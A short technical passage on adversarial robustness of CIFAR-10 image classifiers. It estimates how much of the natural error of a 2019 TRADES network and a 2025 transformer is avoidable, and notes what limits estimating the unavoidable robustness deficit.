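Some photographs are ambiguous and some test labels are wrong, so natural error has a minimum, R*. The error of the best classifier so far is an upper bound on R*. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* cites an accuracy of over 99% on CIFAR-10, so R* is at most about 1% for that dataset. The sampling error of the accuracy figure is only 0.1 points. The remaining 1% includes wrong labels and the network's own mistakes as well as ambiguous pictures, so ambiguity alone may account for much less.

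At least 14 of the 15.1 points of natural error in the 2019 TRADES network were therefore avoidable in principle, as are at least 3.2 of the 4.2 points in the 2025 transformer. The training method explains much of the TRADES network's avoidable error. Zhang and colleagues trained a network of the same architecture without attacks, and its natural error was 4.7%, about 10 points lower. The 2025 transformer has a lower natural error than this undefended network, but it was trained on far more data.

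The 99% figure does not limit the unavoidable part of the *deficit*. Pydi's estimates of J* cannot rule out that the classes come within 2ε of each other among images that nobody has collected. If they do, some of the transformer's 20.8-point deficit would be unavoidable for any classifier with natural error as low as the transformer's.
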